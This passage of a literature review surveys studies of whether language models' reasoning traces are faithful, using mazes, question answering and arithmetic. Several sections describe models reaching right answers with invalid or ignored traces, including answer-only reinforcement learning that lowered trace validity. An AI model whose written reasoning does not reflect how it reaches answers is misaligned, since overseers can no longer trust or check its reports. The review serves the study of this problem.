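Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The input gives the start, the goal and the walls. The answer is a plan, which is correct if it is a legal path to the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

The trace before the plan is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has explored. At each step it explores the open cell *n* with the lowest value of

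*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start and *h*(*n*) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each line of the log records one cell joining the open or the closed list, with its coordinates and both costs.

To validate a trace, a program replays it line by line and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. The search must also reach the goal and yield the same path as the plan. This last condition makes trace validity stricter than proof validity as defined for rule puzzles, which doesn't require agreement with the answer.

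Each model has about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type. One type comes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and the other has randomly placed walls. For the swapped condition, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the problems, so each problem was paired with a real A* trace from a different maze.

In the table below, each row is a type of test maze and each column is a way of training. Each cell gives plan accuracy, then the share of correct plans with a valid trace, both in percent. The Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, and the drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves.

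| Test mazes | Wilson, no trace | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 / 97.7 | 83.3 / 0 | 40.8 / 89.0 | 45.8 / 0 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 / 97.2 | 85.0 / 0 | 44.6 / 93.0 | 51.0 / 0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 / 92.0 | 52.6 / 0 | 19.9 / 85.4 | 29.0 / 0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 / 0 | 62.1 / 85.2 | 95.4 / 0 |
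| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 56.2 / 81.1 | 89.1 / 0 |

The swapped models never write a valid trace, yet they do about as well as the correct-trace models on Wilson mazes and 33 points better on random walls. The no-trace model solves only a tenth of the Wilson mazes. The swapped model stayed ahead in repeat random-wall runs with different starting weights or a different shuffle of the traces.

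Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reach a correct plan after an invalid trace, and this happens more often when the search is long. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In 8.2% of the Wilson model's outputs across the five test sets, the log followed all of A*'s rules, but the plan differed from the path that the log yields.

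Training on swapped traces had a large advantage over training on answers alone only in the networks that started from random weights. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, it solved 99.7% of new ones after training on answers alone, 98.0% after swapped traces and 100% after correct traces. On depth-first mazes, the figures were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. Training on answers alone beat swapped traces on four of the five maze types. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with their main finding because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untuned model's 1.3%, but training on answers alone did too.

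An A* log is also a poor substitute for a proof because it records every cell the search visited, including dead ends, while a gold proof contains only the steps that support the conclusion. In rule reasoning, the closest equivalent to an A* log is Iterative ProofWriter's full list of derived conclusions.

### Rewarding the plan alone

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes. The reward depended only on the plan. The table shows each model's scores before and after this training, on the type of maze it was trained on. The last column is derived from the other two.

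| Model | Plan accuracy | Right plans with a valid trace | All mazes with a right plan but an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 | 10.6 → 50.4 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 | 83.3 → 99.5 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 | 89.1 → 98.5 |

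Accuracy rose in every case, but validity rose by only a point in one correct-trace model and fell by almost half in the other. In the random-wall model, the share of all mazes with both a right plan and a valid trace dropped from 45.6% to 38.7%. The training therefore added right plans with invalid traces, and also made the model lose valid traces on some mazes where it previously had both.

Validity also changed in both directions for models that had trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. With a quarter of the traces swapped, validity among right plans on Wilson mazes rose from 84.9% to 91.9%. With three quarters swapped, it fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. The reward may strengthen whichever kind of trace more often comes before a right plan, but there are too few runs to be confident.

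For rule puzzles, this adds a before-and-after comparison to Chen and colleagues' finding that answer-only rewards are associated with unsound reasoning. Even a model that starts out writing mostly valid steps can stop doing so. The risk may be greater with True-or-False questions, because a guess earns the reward half the time, whereas a guessed path through a maze is rarely correct.

### Question answering and the 28% figure

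In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions about a given text. One question, from the CoTemp dataset, asks where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace identifies the question type ("during") and cites the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace gives another question type and an irrelevant fact, but the training answer is still the museum.

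The other datasets are MARCO, which contains real search queries, and bAbI, which contains simple generated stories. The table gives answer accuracy for the three kinds of training. The last column shows how often the trace cites the right facts, first after training on correct traces and then after training on wrong ones.

| Dataset and model | Answers alone | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Right facts cited |
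|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 79.0 → 56.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 79.4 → 73.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 40.6 → 52.5 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 21.4 → 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 24.7 → 0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 24.7 → 0 |

On CoTemp, both models answer better after training on wrong traces than on correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning. But the last column shows that Llama still cites the right facts for 73.6% of the CoTemp questions after training on wrong traces, and on MARCO both models cite them more often than after training on correct traces. Training on wrong traces therefore left useful content in the models' traces on those two datasets and removed it only on bAbI, where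 Llama lost 8 points and Qwen gained one. The CoTemp result also reversed with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 82.0% after correct traces and 79.3% after wrong ones.

The study is often summed up by the figure 28%, but it is unclear whether this measures how often a valid proof leads to a right answer. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Bhambri and colleagues write that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems, which could mean that both were right on 28% of all problems. On their project page, they write "only 28% of the time", which suggests a share of the correct traces. They don't give the calculation, and their other figures don't show which reading is correct.

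For Llama trained on correct traces, Bhambri and colleagues report correct traces before wrong answers in 51.8% of cases on CoTemp, 94.8% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. The MARCO figure can't be a share of all questions, because only two thirds of the answers were wrong. If all three figures are shares of the correct traces, then 48%, 5% and 95% of correct traces preceded right answers. These results differ too much for a single average to mean much. The MARCO figure may also reflect strict scoring, since a fifth of that dataset's questions ask for a description, which a model can word in many ways.

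Bhambri and colleagues also claim that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are statistically independent. Their test found no significant association, but that doesn't prove independence, and they tested only the models trained on wrong traces, where one would least expect a connection.

These traces contain no derivation, so they are only a limited analogy for proofs from facts and rules. Citing a relevant fact is closer to how PRover's node head selects sentences. A model that picks the right sentence must still work out what follows from it. Readers nevertheless find such traces convincing. When 100 people rated four kinds of trace on how well they helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, the correct traces scored highest, at 4.86 out of 5.

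### School arithmetic with checkable steps

The closest of the three tasks to a rule-based proof is the one that Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used. Their problems come from iGSM, a generator of school arithmetic in which each quantity depends on others, much as a conclusion depends on earlier ones. In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea, every salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and every manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that numbers wrap around to 0 after 22. The correct trace defines five quantities in turn:

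- ilea per manatee: 18
- manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16
- organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 14

The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which are irrelevant to the answer. A program checks that each step uses exactly the right earlier quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. It doesn't check which operation combines the quantities, so it can pass a trace that adds where it should multiply.

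Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. The worked example has five operations. The table gives answer accuracy in percent. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero makes 0 a common answer.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 8 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
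|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 34.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| None | 87.6 | 84.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped model's 81.7% comes from short problems. The model correctly answers nearly every problem with up to four operations, two thirds of those with eight, and a fifth of those with 15. Beyond the training range, it does barely better than always answering 0. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

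On this task, irrelevant steps are worse than no steps, since the model with no trace beats the swapped model at every length from 5 to 15 operations. The gap is 18 points at 8 operations.

In the shuffled versions, the words and numbers from the opening sentences are in random order and the remaining sentences are intact. None of these traces passes the checker, yet light shuffling barely lowers performance. Content may still matter, because the shuffled block contains the problem's names and values, which later steps can use even though a person couldn't read the block as a derivation. When the whole trace is shuffled, the model does worse than with no trace.

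### Right answers that survive a wrong step

Puduppully and colleagues also counted how often the model trained on correct traces gave an answer that disagreed with its trace. Their counts are enough to fill in the full answer-by-proof table, shown here as percentages of the 4,096 problems at each length.

| Operations | Both right | Only answer right | Only trace valid | Both wrong | Right answers among valid traces | Right answers among invalid traces |
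|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 41 |
| 20 | 77.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 13.5 | 96 | 32 |
| 23 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 39.3 | 94 | 32 |

This measures valid traces with wrong answers more cleanly than the 28% figure does. Even on the hardest problems, only 6% of valid traces precede a wrong answer, and some of those traces must use the wrong operation, an error the checker overlooks.

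Right answers with invalid traces are more common. They make up 0.5% of right answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long left that share about the same.

Many of these answers could have come from the trace. At 23 operations, 750 right answers have invalid traces. In 234 of them, a step uses the wrong quantity but gets the same value. In the manatee problem, for example, a model might add the number of manatees per marsh where it should add salivary glands, and both are 21. In another 119, a wrong value doesn't affect the answer because a later step multiplies it by zero. A person who followed these traces line by line would also get the right answer. They resemble Iterative ProofWriter's mismatches, in which a wrong citation didn't change the conclusion. Nearly half of the 750 traces don't parse, so the problem could be anything from a notation error to an answer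 that the model didn't compute in the trace.

Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, took the traces of models trained on it as evidence of planning, because the traces contain only the quantities needed for the answer. Puduppully and colleagues found that whether a model leaves out unneeded quantities depends heavily on its training data. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained on traces that compute every quantity produced traces free of unneeded steps only 40% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the usual model.

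They also kept the text but changed the question to ask about an intermediate quantity. The usual model then sometimes continued toward the quantity originally asked for. But even in the versions with the most irrelevant sentences, it added unneeded steps to only about 10% of the traces with right answers, so most of what it writes still depends on the question. For rule puzzles, this suggests that a short, relevant proof may reflect the style of the gold proofs more than any selection by the model.

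### Extra computation or useful content

Swapped traces help greatly in mazes and do harm in arithmetic. One explanation for the maze result is that writing more tokens helps whatever their content, because the network runs once for every token. Later tokens can draw on the internal results of earlier runs, so a model could work on the real maze while writing the log of another. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest a broader version of this idea, which they call speculative. A trace may work as an addition *A* to the task *T* that makes success more likely:

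*P*(solved | *T* + *A*) > *P*(solved | *T*)

Nothing in this inequality requires *A* to make sense to a person.

Extra tokens can help only to a limited extent. In each run, information passes through a fixed number of layers, 12 in the arithmetic models. More tokens allow more calculations in parallel, but a chain of dependent steps too long for those layers needs intermediate results written in the text, so that the next run can start from them. A swapped trace contains another problem's results. Puduppully and colleagues describe earlier work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman that fits this account. Meaningless filler tokens nearly matched a real trace on a task whose parts can run in parallel, but didn't seem to replace a trace of dependent steps.

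That would explain why the swapped arithmetic model fails as problems need more operations. The unfamiliar mazes differ in layout but have the same grid, and they aren't necessarily harder. The swapped random-wall model does better on drunkard's-walk mazes than on random-wall mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only with a correct-trace model, so it is unknown whether a swapped model would also fail on them.

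Even for mazes, swapped logs may help by teaching a new network about grids rather than by giving it extra computation, since a log from another maze still shows which cells are neighbors and how distances work. The Qwen3-8B result fits the grid explanation better, because that pretrained model learned the task from answers alone and gained nothing from swapped logs on most maze types. Training a model with the same amount of meaningless filler would help to separate the two explanations, but neither study reports this test.

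Most rule puzzles are on the easy side of the limit. RuleTaker proofs chain at most about five rules, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a 12-layer network can apply rules in sequence without writing anything. All-At-Once ProofWriter labels depth-5 questions almost perfectly, as one would expect if the content of a proof isn't needed at such depths. A model trained on swapped proofs would probably label these questions well too, helped by cues and by having only two or three labels to choose from. Its accuracy should fall on much longer chains, where a model trained on valid proofs would have the advantage if it could write them correctly. On the longest kinship stories, though, the no-proof control beat every model that wrote proofs.

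## Modular arithmetic: when training makes the answer depend on the written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested whether a model trained on valid steps uses them, which training on swapped traces doesn't show. They trained small transformers on arithmetic problems with one written step, then edited the step to see whether the answer changed. They also varied how often the training data contained errors. The models relied on the written step when the steps in their training data were error-free, but did not when those steps were wrong often enough.

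### One expression, one step, one result

All calculations are modulo 97. Each example has an expression, a step that carries out the multiplication, and a result:

*a* × *b* ± *c* → *d* ± *c* → *o*

For instance, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which is −1, or 96 modulo 97.

Suppose someone replaces the step with 30 − 19 and prompts the model for the result. The model outputs 11 if it works from the step, but still outputs 96 if it works from the original expression.

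Wang and colleagues call these stepwise and skip-step reasoning. Let *M*(*e*₁, *e*₂) be the model's result when it sees expression *e*₁ and step *e*₂. Let *f*(*e*₁) be the correct value of the expression and *f*₂(*e*₂) the correct value of the step. Then:

- Stepwise: *M*(*e*₁, *e*₂) = *f*₂(*e*₂)
- Skip-step: *M*(*e*₁, *e*₂) = *f*(*e*₁)

Each equation must hold for every expression and every step, including pairs that disagree. In error-free data the expression and the step never disagree, so *f*(*e*₁) and *f*₂(*e*₂) are always equal and both kinds of model fit the data perfectly. A model could then get every step and every result right without using the step it wrote. Zhong's (2026) blog post about the study, *emergent reasoning*, gives this as the reason for intervening on the step.

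### Measuring consistency and dependence

Two of the study's measures use the chains the model writes itself. The first is the share of wrong steps that precede a right result, which is the rate of right answers among wrong proofs. The second is the share of right results that follow a wrong step. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the second share would be 17% (160 of 950).

A guess is right only about 1% of the time here, so a right result after a wrong step is rarely luck. Models trained on noisy data also produce plenty of wrong steps to examine, because they sample from their predicted probabilities and so reproduce the errors in their training data.

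The other two measures track how the result changes when a random number replaces *d* in the model's step. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of all 97 possible results before and after the edit, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. The second is the non-flip rate, the share of edits after which the most probable result stays the same. It is 100% for a perfect skip-step model and about 1% for a perfect stepwise one, since the random number occasionally equals the original.

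The non-flip rate doesn't show what the answer changed to, so Wang and colleagues also measured how far the model's output was from what perfect stepwise and skip-step models would give.

### Noise in the expression and noise in the step

The main model has three layers and trained from scratch on 2 million examples, going through them about 16 times. Wang and colleagues set two noise levels separately. Prompt noise is the probability that a random number replaces *a* or *b* in the expression. Step noise is the probability that one replaces *d* in the step. Neither changes the result, which is always correct for the original expression:

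- with step noise: 2 × 9 − 19 → 30 − 19 → 96
- with prompt noise: 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

In the first case the result matches the expression, and in the second it matches the step.

With no noise, the non-flip rate was zero and the average divergence was 24.7, a very large change. The models had learned to use the step even though ignoring it would have fitted the data just as well.

As step noise increased, the non-flip rate and the rate of right results among wrong steps stayed close to zero up to a critical level, then rose sharply. This threshold depends on the prompt noise. Wang and colleagues plot it without giving numbers, but they say that it is higher than the prompt noise, and that with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise the model ended up skipping the step. For 1% prompt noise, the threshold must therefore lie between 1% and 10%.

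A short calculation shows why the two noise levels have to be compared with each other. Write *ε*₁ for prompt noise and *ε*₂ for step noise. When an expression and its step disagree, the odds that the result matches the expression and not the step are

(1 − *ε*₁)*ε*₂ : *ε*₁(1 − *ε*₂)

| Prompt noise | Step noise | Odds, expression to step | What the model learned by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11 : 1 | skip-step |
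| 10% | 10% | 1 : 1 | mixed |
| 10% | 1% | 1 : 11 | stepwise |

A model that only minimized its errors would start relying on the expression over the step as soon as step noise exceeded prompt noise. The actual models kept relying on the step slightly past that point.

Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning unfaithful, which is a fair description of the written step's role. But in the first row of the table, skip-step reasoning also raises accuracy from about 90% to about 99%. The steps in the training data are less reliable than the expressions, so the model answers more accurately without using the steps.

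### Why the models prefer the step

Wang and colleagues attribute both the delay and the result with clean data to a bias toward simple rules. Computing the result from the step takes one operation, while computing it from the expression takes two. There are also only 18,818 possible steps, compared with about 1.8 million expressions. When both rules predict equally well, training tends to find the simpler one.

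If this is right, making the expression harder should make the models more tolerant of bad steps. Wang and colleagues tested this with expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × *c* − *d*, where the written step carries out the first two operations and leaves only the subtraction. With prompt noise at 1%, these models did tolerate more step noise before they switched. They also reduced the modulus to 29 for this experiment, and don't make clear whether they did the same for the two-operation models used for comparison. If those models kept the modulus of 97, the change in modulus could account for some of the difference.

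To test whether the models use the step because it comes right before the result, Wang and colleagues put the step first and the expression second, using clean data. The model still answered from the simpler expression, *d* ± *c*. Edits to that expression kept the non-flip rate at zero, and the divergence was 26.0.

According to the paper's text, both consistency ratios for this test fell from 1 to 0 after the swap, but the table shows them rising from 0 to 1.00 and 0.99. The table is more plausible. After the swap, the model is given 18 − 19 and has to write a multiplication that could have led to it, and 96 pairs of numbers multiply to 18 modulo 97. If the scoring counts only the original pair as correct, the model will match it about 1% of the time and still get the result right. The ratio of 0.99 would then have the same cause as some of the exact-match mismatches in rule puzzles, where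 a valid derivation differs from the gold one.

### From stepwise to skip-step during training

A model can also change its method during training. With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, Wang and colleagues observed four phases. Within about 1,000 training steps, the model learned where to put the operators and arrows. It then learned to compute the result from the written step, which gave it about 90% accuracy. In the third phase, which the researchers call mixed reasoning, it gave the result that the expression and the step both implied, but if they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally, it learned to work from the expression alone, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

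Prediction entropy, a measure of uncertainty, therefore rose for a while in the middle of training, even though the loss kept falling. This is possible because the loss penalizes a confident wrong answer more than an uncertain one. Given the noise levels, the lowest achievable average loss on the result is about 0.78 for stepwise reasoning, 0.49 for mixed and 0.10 for skip-step. Each change of method lowers this limit, although the first doesn't change accuracy.

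The non-flip rate can be misleading in the mixed phase. If an edit makes the model spread its probability over 97 numbers, the most probable result will nearly always change, so the rate will be near zero, just as it would be if the model were following the step. In the 10%–10% setting, where the model never left the mixed phase, the edit affects the answer but doesn't determine it.

Wang and colleagues interpret the rise in uncertainty as an early form of self-verification. The network's internal states for consistent and inconsistent chains move further apart as the mixed phase begins, then closer together when the model switches to skip-step reasoning, so the states do reflect the disagreement for a time. But Wang and colleagues didn't alter these states to test whether the uncertainty depends on them, and "verification" may be too strong a word for comparing two numbers.

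The order of the phases is more stable than their timing, and it reappeared with moduli of 83 and 113. But a five-layer model at modulus 97 moved to skip-step reasoning so quickly that the rise in uncertainty disappeared, and in other runs a different random draw of the training data sometimes changed the phase in which the model finished. Longer training tended to favor skip-step reasoning when step noise was high. With clean data, the model gains nothing by switching, which fits the arithmetic models of Puduppully and colleagues, where doubling the training barely changed the share of right answers with invalid traces.

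Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, similarly tracked the training of models whose intermediate steps are internal vectors instead of text. During training, the effect of those steps on the answer declined when the answer was a choice between two options and grew when it was open-ended. A True-or-False format may therefore make intermediate steps easier to bypass, although hidden vectors are only loosely comparable to written proofs.

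### The shortcut experiment

Wang and colleagues also looked at problems where the result can be guessed from part of the expression. They used the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → *o* with a modulus of 38, and treated *c* = 0, 2 or 19 as shortcuts, reasoning that these values make a result of 0 very likely. The result is always 0 for *c* = 0 and is 0 half the time for *c* = 19, but only about 5% of the time for *c* = 2.

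They conclude that shortcuts encourage skip-step reasoning, but they contradict themselves about the evidence. According to the text, the non-flip rate is lower on the shortcut problems than on the full test set throughout training. According to the caption of the same plot, it becomes large early on. "Lower" is probably a mistake, because only a higher rate would support their conclusion, and their other measures also suggest a higher rate. On the shortcut problems, right results followed wrong steps more often, and edits changed the output probabilities less.

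Even a higher rate wouldn't establish the conclusion, because some edits to these problems can't change the correct result. If *c* is 0, the result is 0 whatever number the step contains. The table gives the non-flip rate a perfect stepwise model would have.

| Value of *c* | Random edits that leave the step's value unchanged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 2 | 5% |
| Average of the three | 52% |
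| Average of all 38 values | 8% |

A model that always followed its step would thus look far less faithful on the shortcut problems than on the full set. The same arithmetic inflates the rate of right results after wrong steps, much as multiplication by zero let some invalid traces reach the right answer in the school-arithmetic study. Restricting the test to edits that change the step's value would fix this. Without that restriction, the experiment can't distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that multiplies correctly.

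### Longer chains in pretrained models

A single step is easy to skip, and the models in the study evidently learned to do so within three layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a general limit for longer chains. If the chain is replaced with something that doesn't depend on its content, a transformer can do no better than a network allowed only a fixed number of passes. On a task that such a network can't solve, any accuracy above the network's must come from the chain's content. The limit doesn't guarantee this dependence for two operations modulo 97, because such a network can solve that task directly.

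Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, edited longer chains in 25 openly available models. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and had the model continue. An answer counted as following the edit only if the continuation and the final arrangement were exactly what the wrong arrangement implied, which is a stricter test than the non-flip rate.

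The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97–100% of the time. Much of this increase reflects the larger models' ability to carry out the swaps. But among models that could do the task reasonably well, the larger ones also followed more edits on problems where their own steps had been correct up to the edit. Without written steps, none of these models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, so they needed the written steps to solve them.

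Difficulty has a similar effect on more ordinary questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the edit changed a number or operation, 3.9% of the new answers were wrong on grade-school math problems and 64.5% were wrong on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. This agrees with the harder-expression test, though some of the wrong answers may come from mistakes unrelated to the edit, which are also more common on hard problems.

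The 3.9% looks hard to reconcile with Bao and colleagues' finding that changing numbers in the reasoning almost eliminated GPT-3.5's right answers on similar problems. The results probably differ because GPT-3.5 had to answer straight after the altered reasoning, whereas Gemma could keep writing and recover.

### Noisy proofs in rule reasoning

For rule puzzles, the study's most useful idea is to compare two sources of information, the theory and the proof. This comparison applies only to models that write or compute the proof before the answer, which excludes PRover, with its separate heads, and All-At-Once ProofWriter.

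It does suggest why the standard version of PRobr, which computes its answer from its predicted proof, was usually right even when the proof didn't match. That version learned from its own faulty proofs paired with right answers, which amounts to training with heavy step noise and no prompt noise. The variant that learned from gold proofs, and relied on them more, had no step noise. Swapped traces are the extreme case of step noise.

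Most gold proofs contain no errors, which should make a model's answer more likely to depend on the proof. It is unclear how much error in the proofs would change this, because the theories in these datasets also contain no errors, and the lowest prompt noise for which Wang and colleagues report a threshold is 1%. Since the threshold falls as prompt noise falls, even a small share of faulty proofs might be enough to make a model answer from the theory.

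The simplicity bias could also lead a model to ignore its proof, even if every proof in training was correct. In arithmetic modulo 97, using the written step is the easiest way to get the result, but in a rule puzzle it may be easier to use a statistical cue such as the number of rules.

Randomly replacing a number also poorly imitates the mistakes people and models make. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguished static noise, which alters a line after the program has finished the calculation, from dynamic noise, which enters during the calculation and carries through to later lines. A 410-million-parameter model learned addition perfectly even when static noise altered 70% of the digits in every trace, but dynamic noise did more harm at lower levels. They measured accuracy but did not test whether the answer depended on the trace.

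The step noise in the modular-arithmetic study is static, meaning that the result stays right despite errors in the steps. Such errors teach a model to ignore its steps, whereas an error that carried through to the result would reward the model for following them. This matters when training on model-written proofs filtered for the right answer, because the filter removes many of the errors that carried through and keeps the ones that made no difference.

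Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer applies a similar filter, and Wang and colleagues leave it for future work. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this kind of training on 40 tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. They cut the reasoning off at each token and compared the probability of the final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. By this measure, the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, training the model to answer without it worked about as well. A small amount of training on good written solutions beforehand made the answers depend more on the reasoning, as did adding a reward for that dependence.
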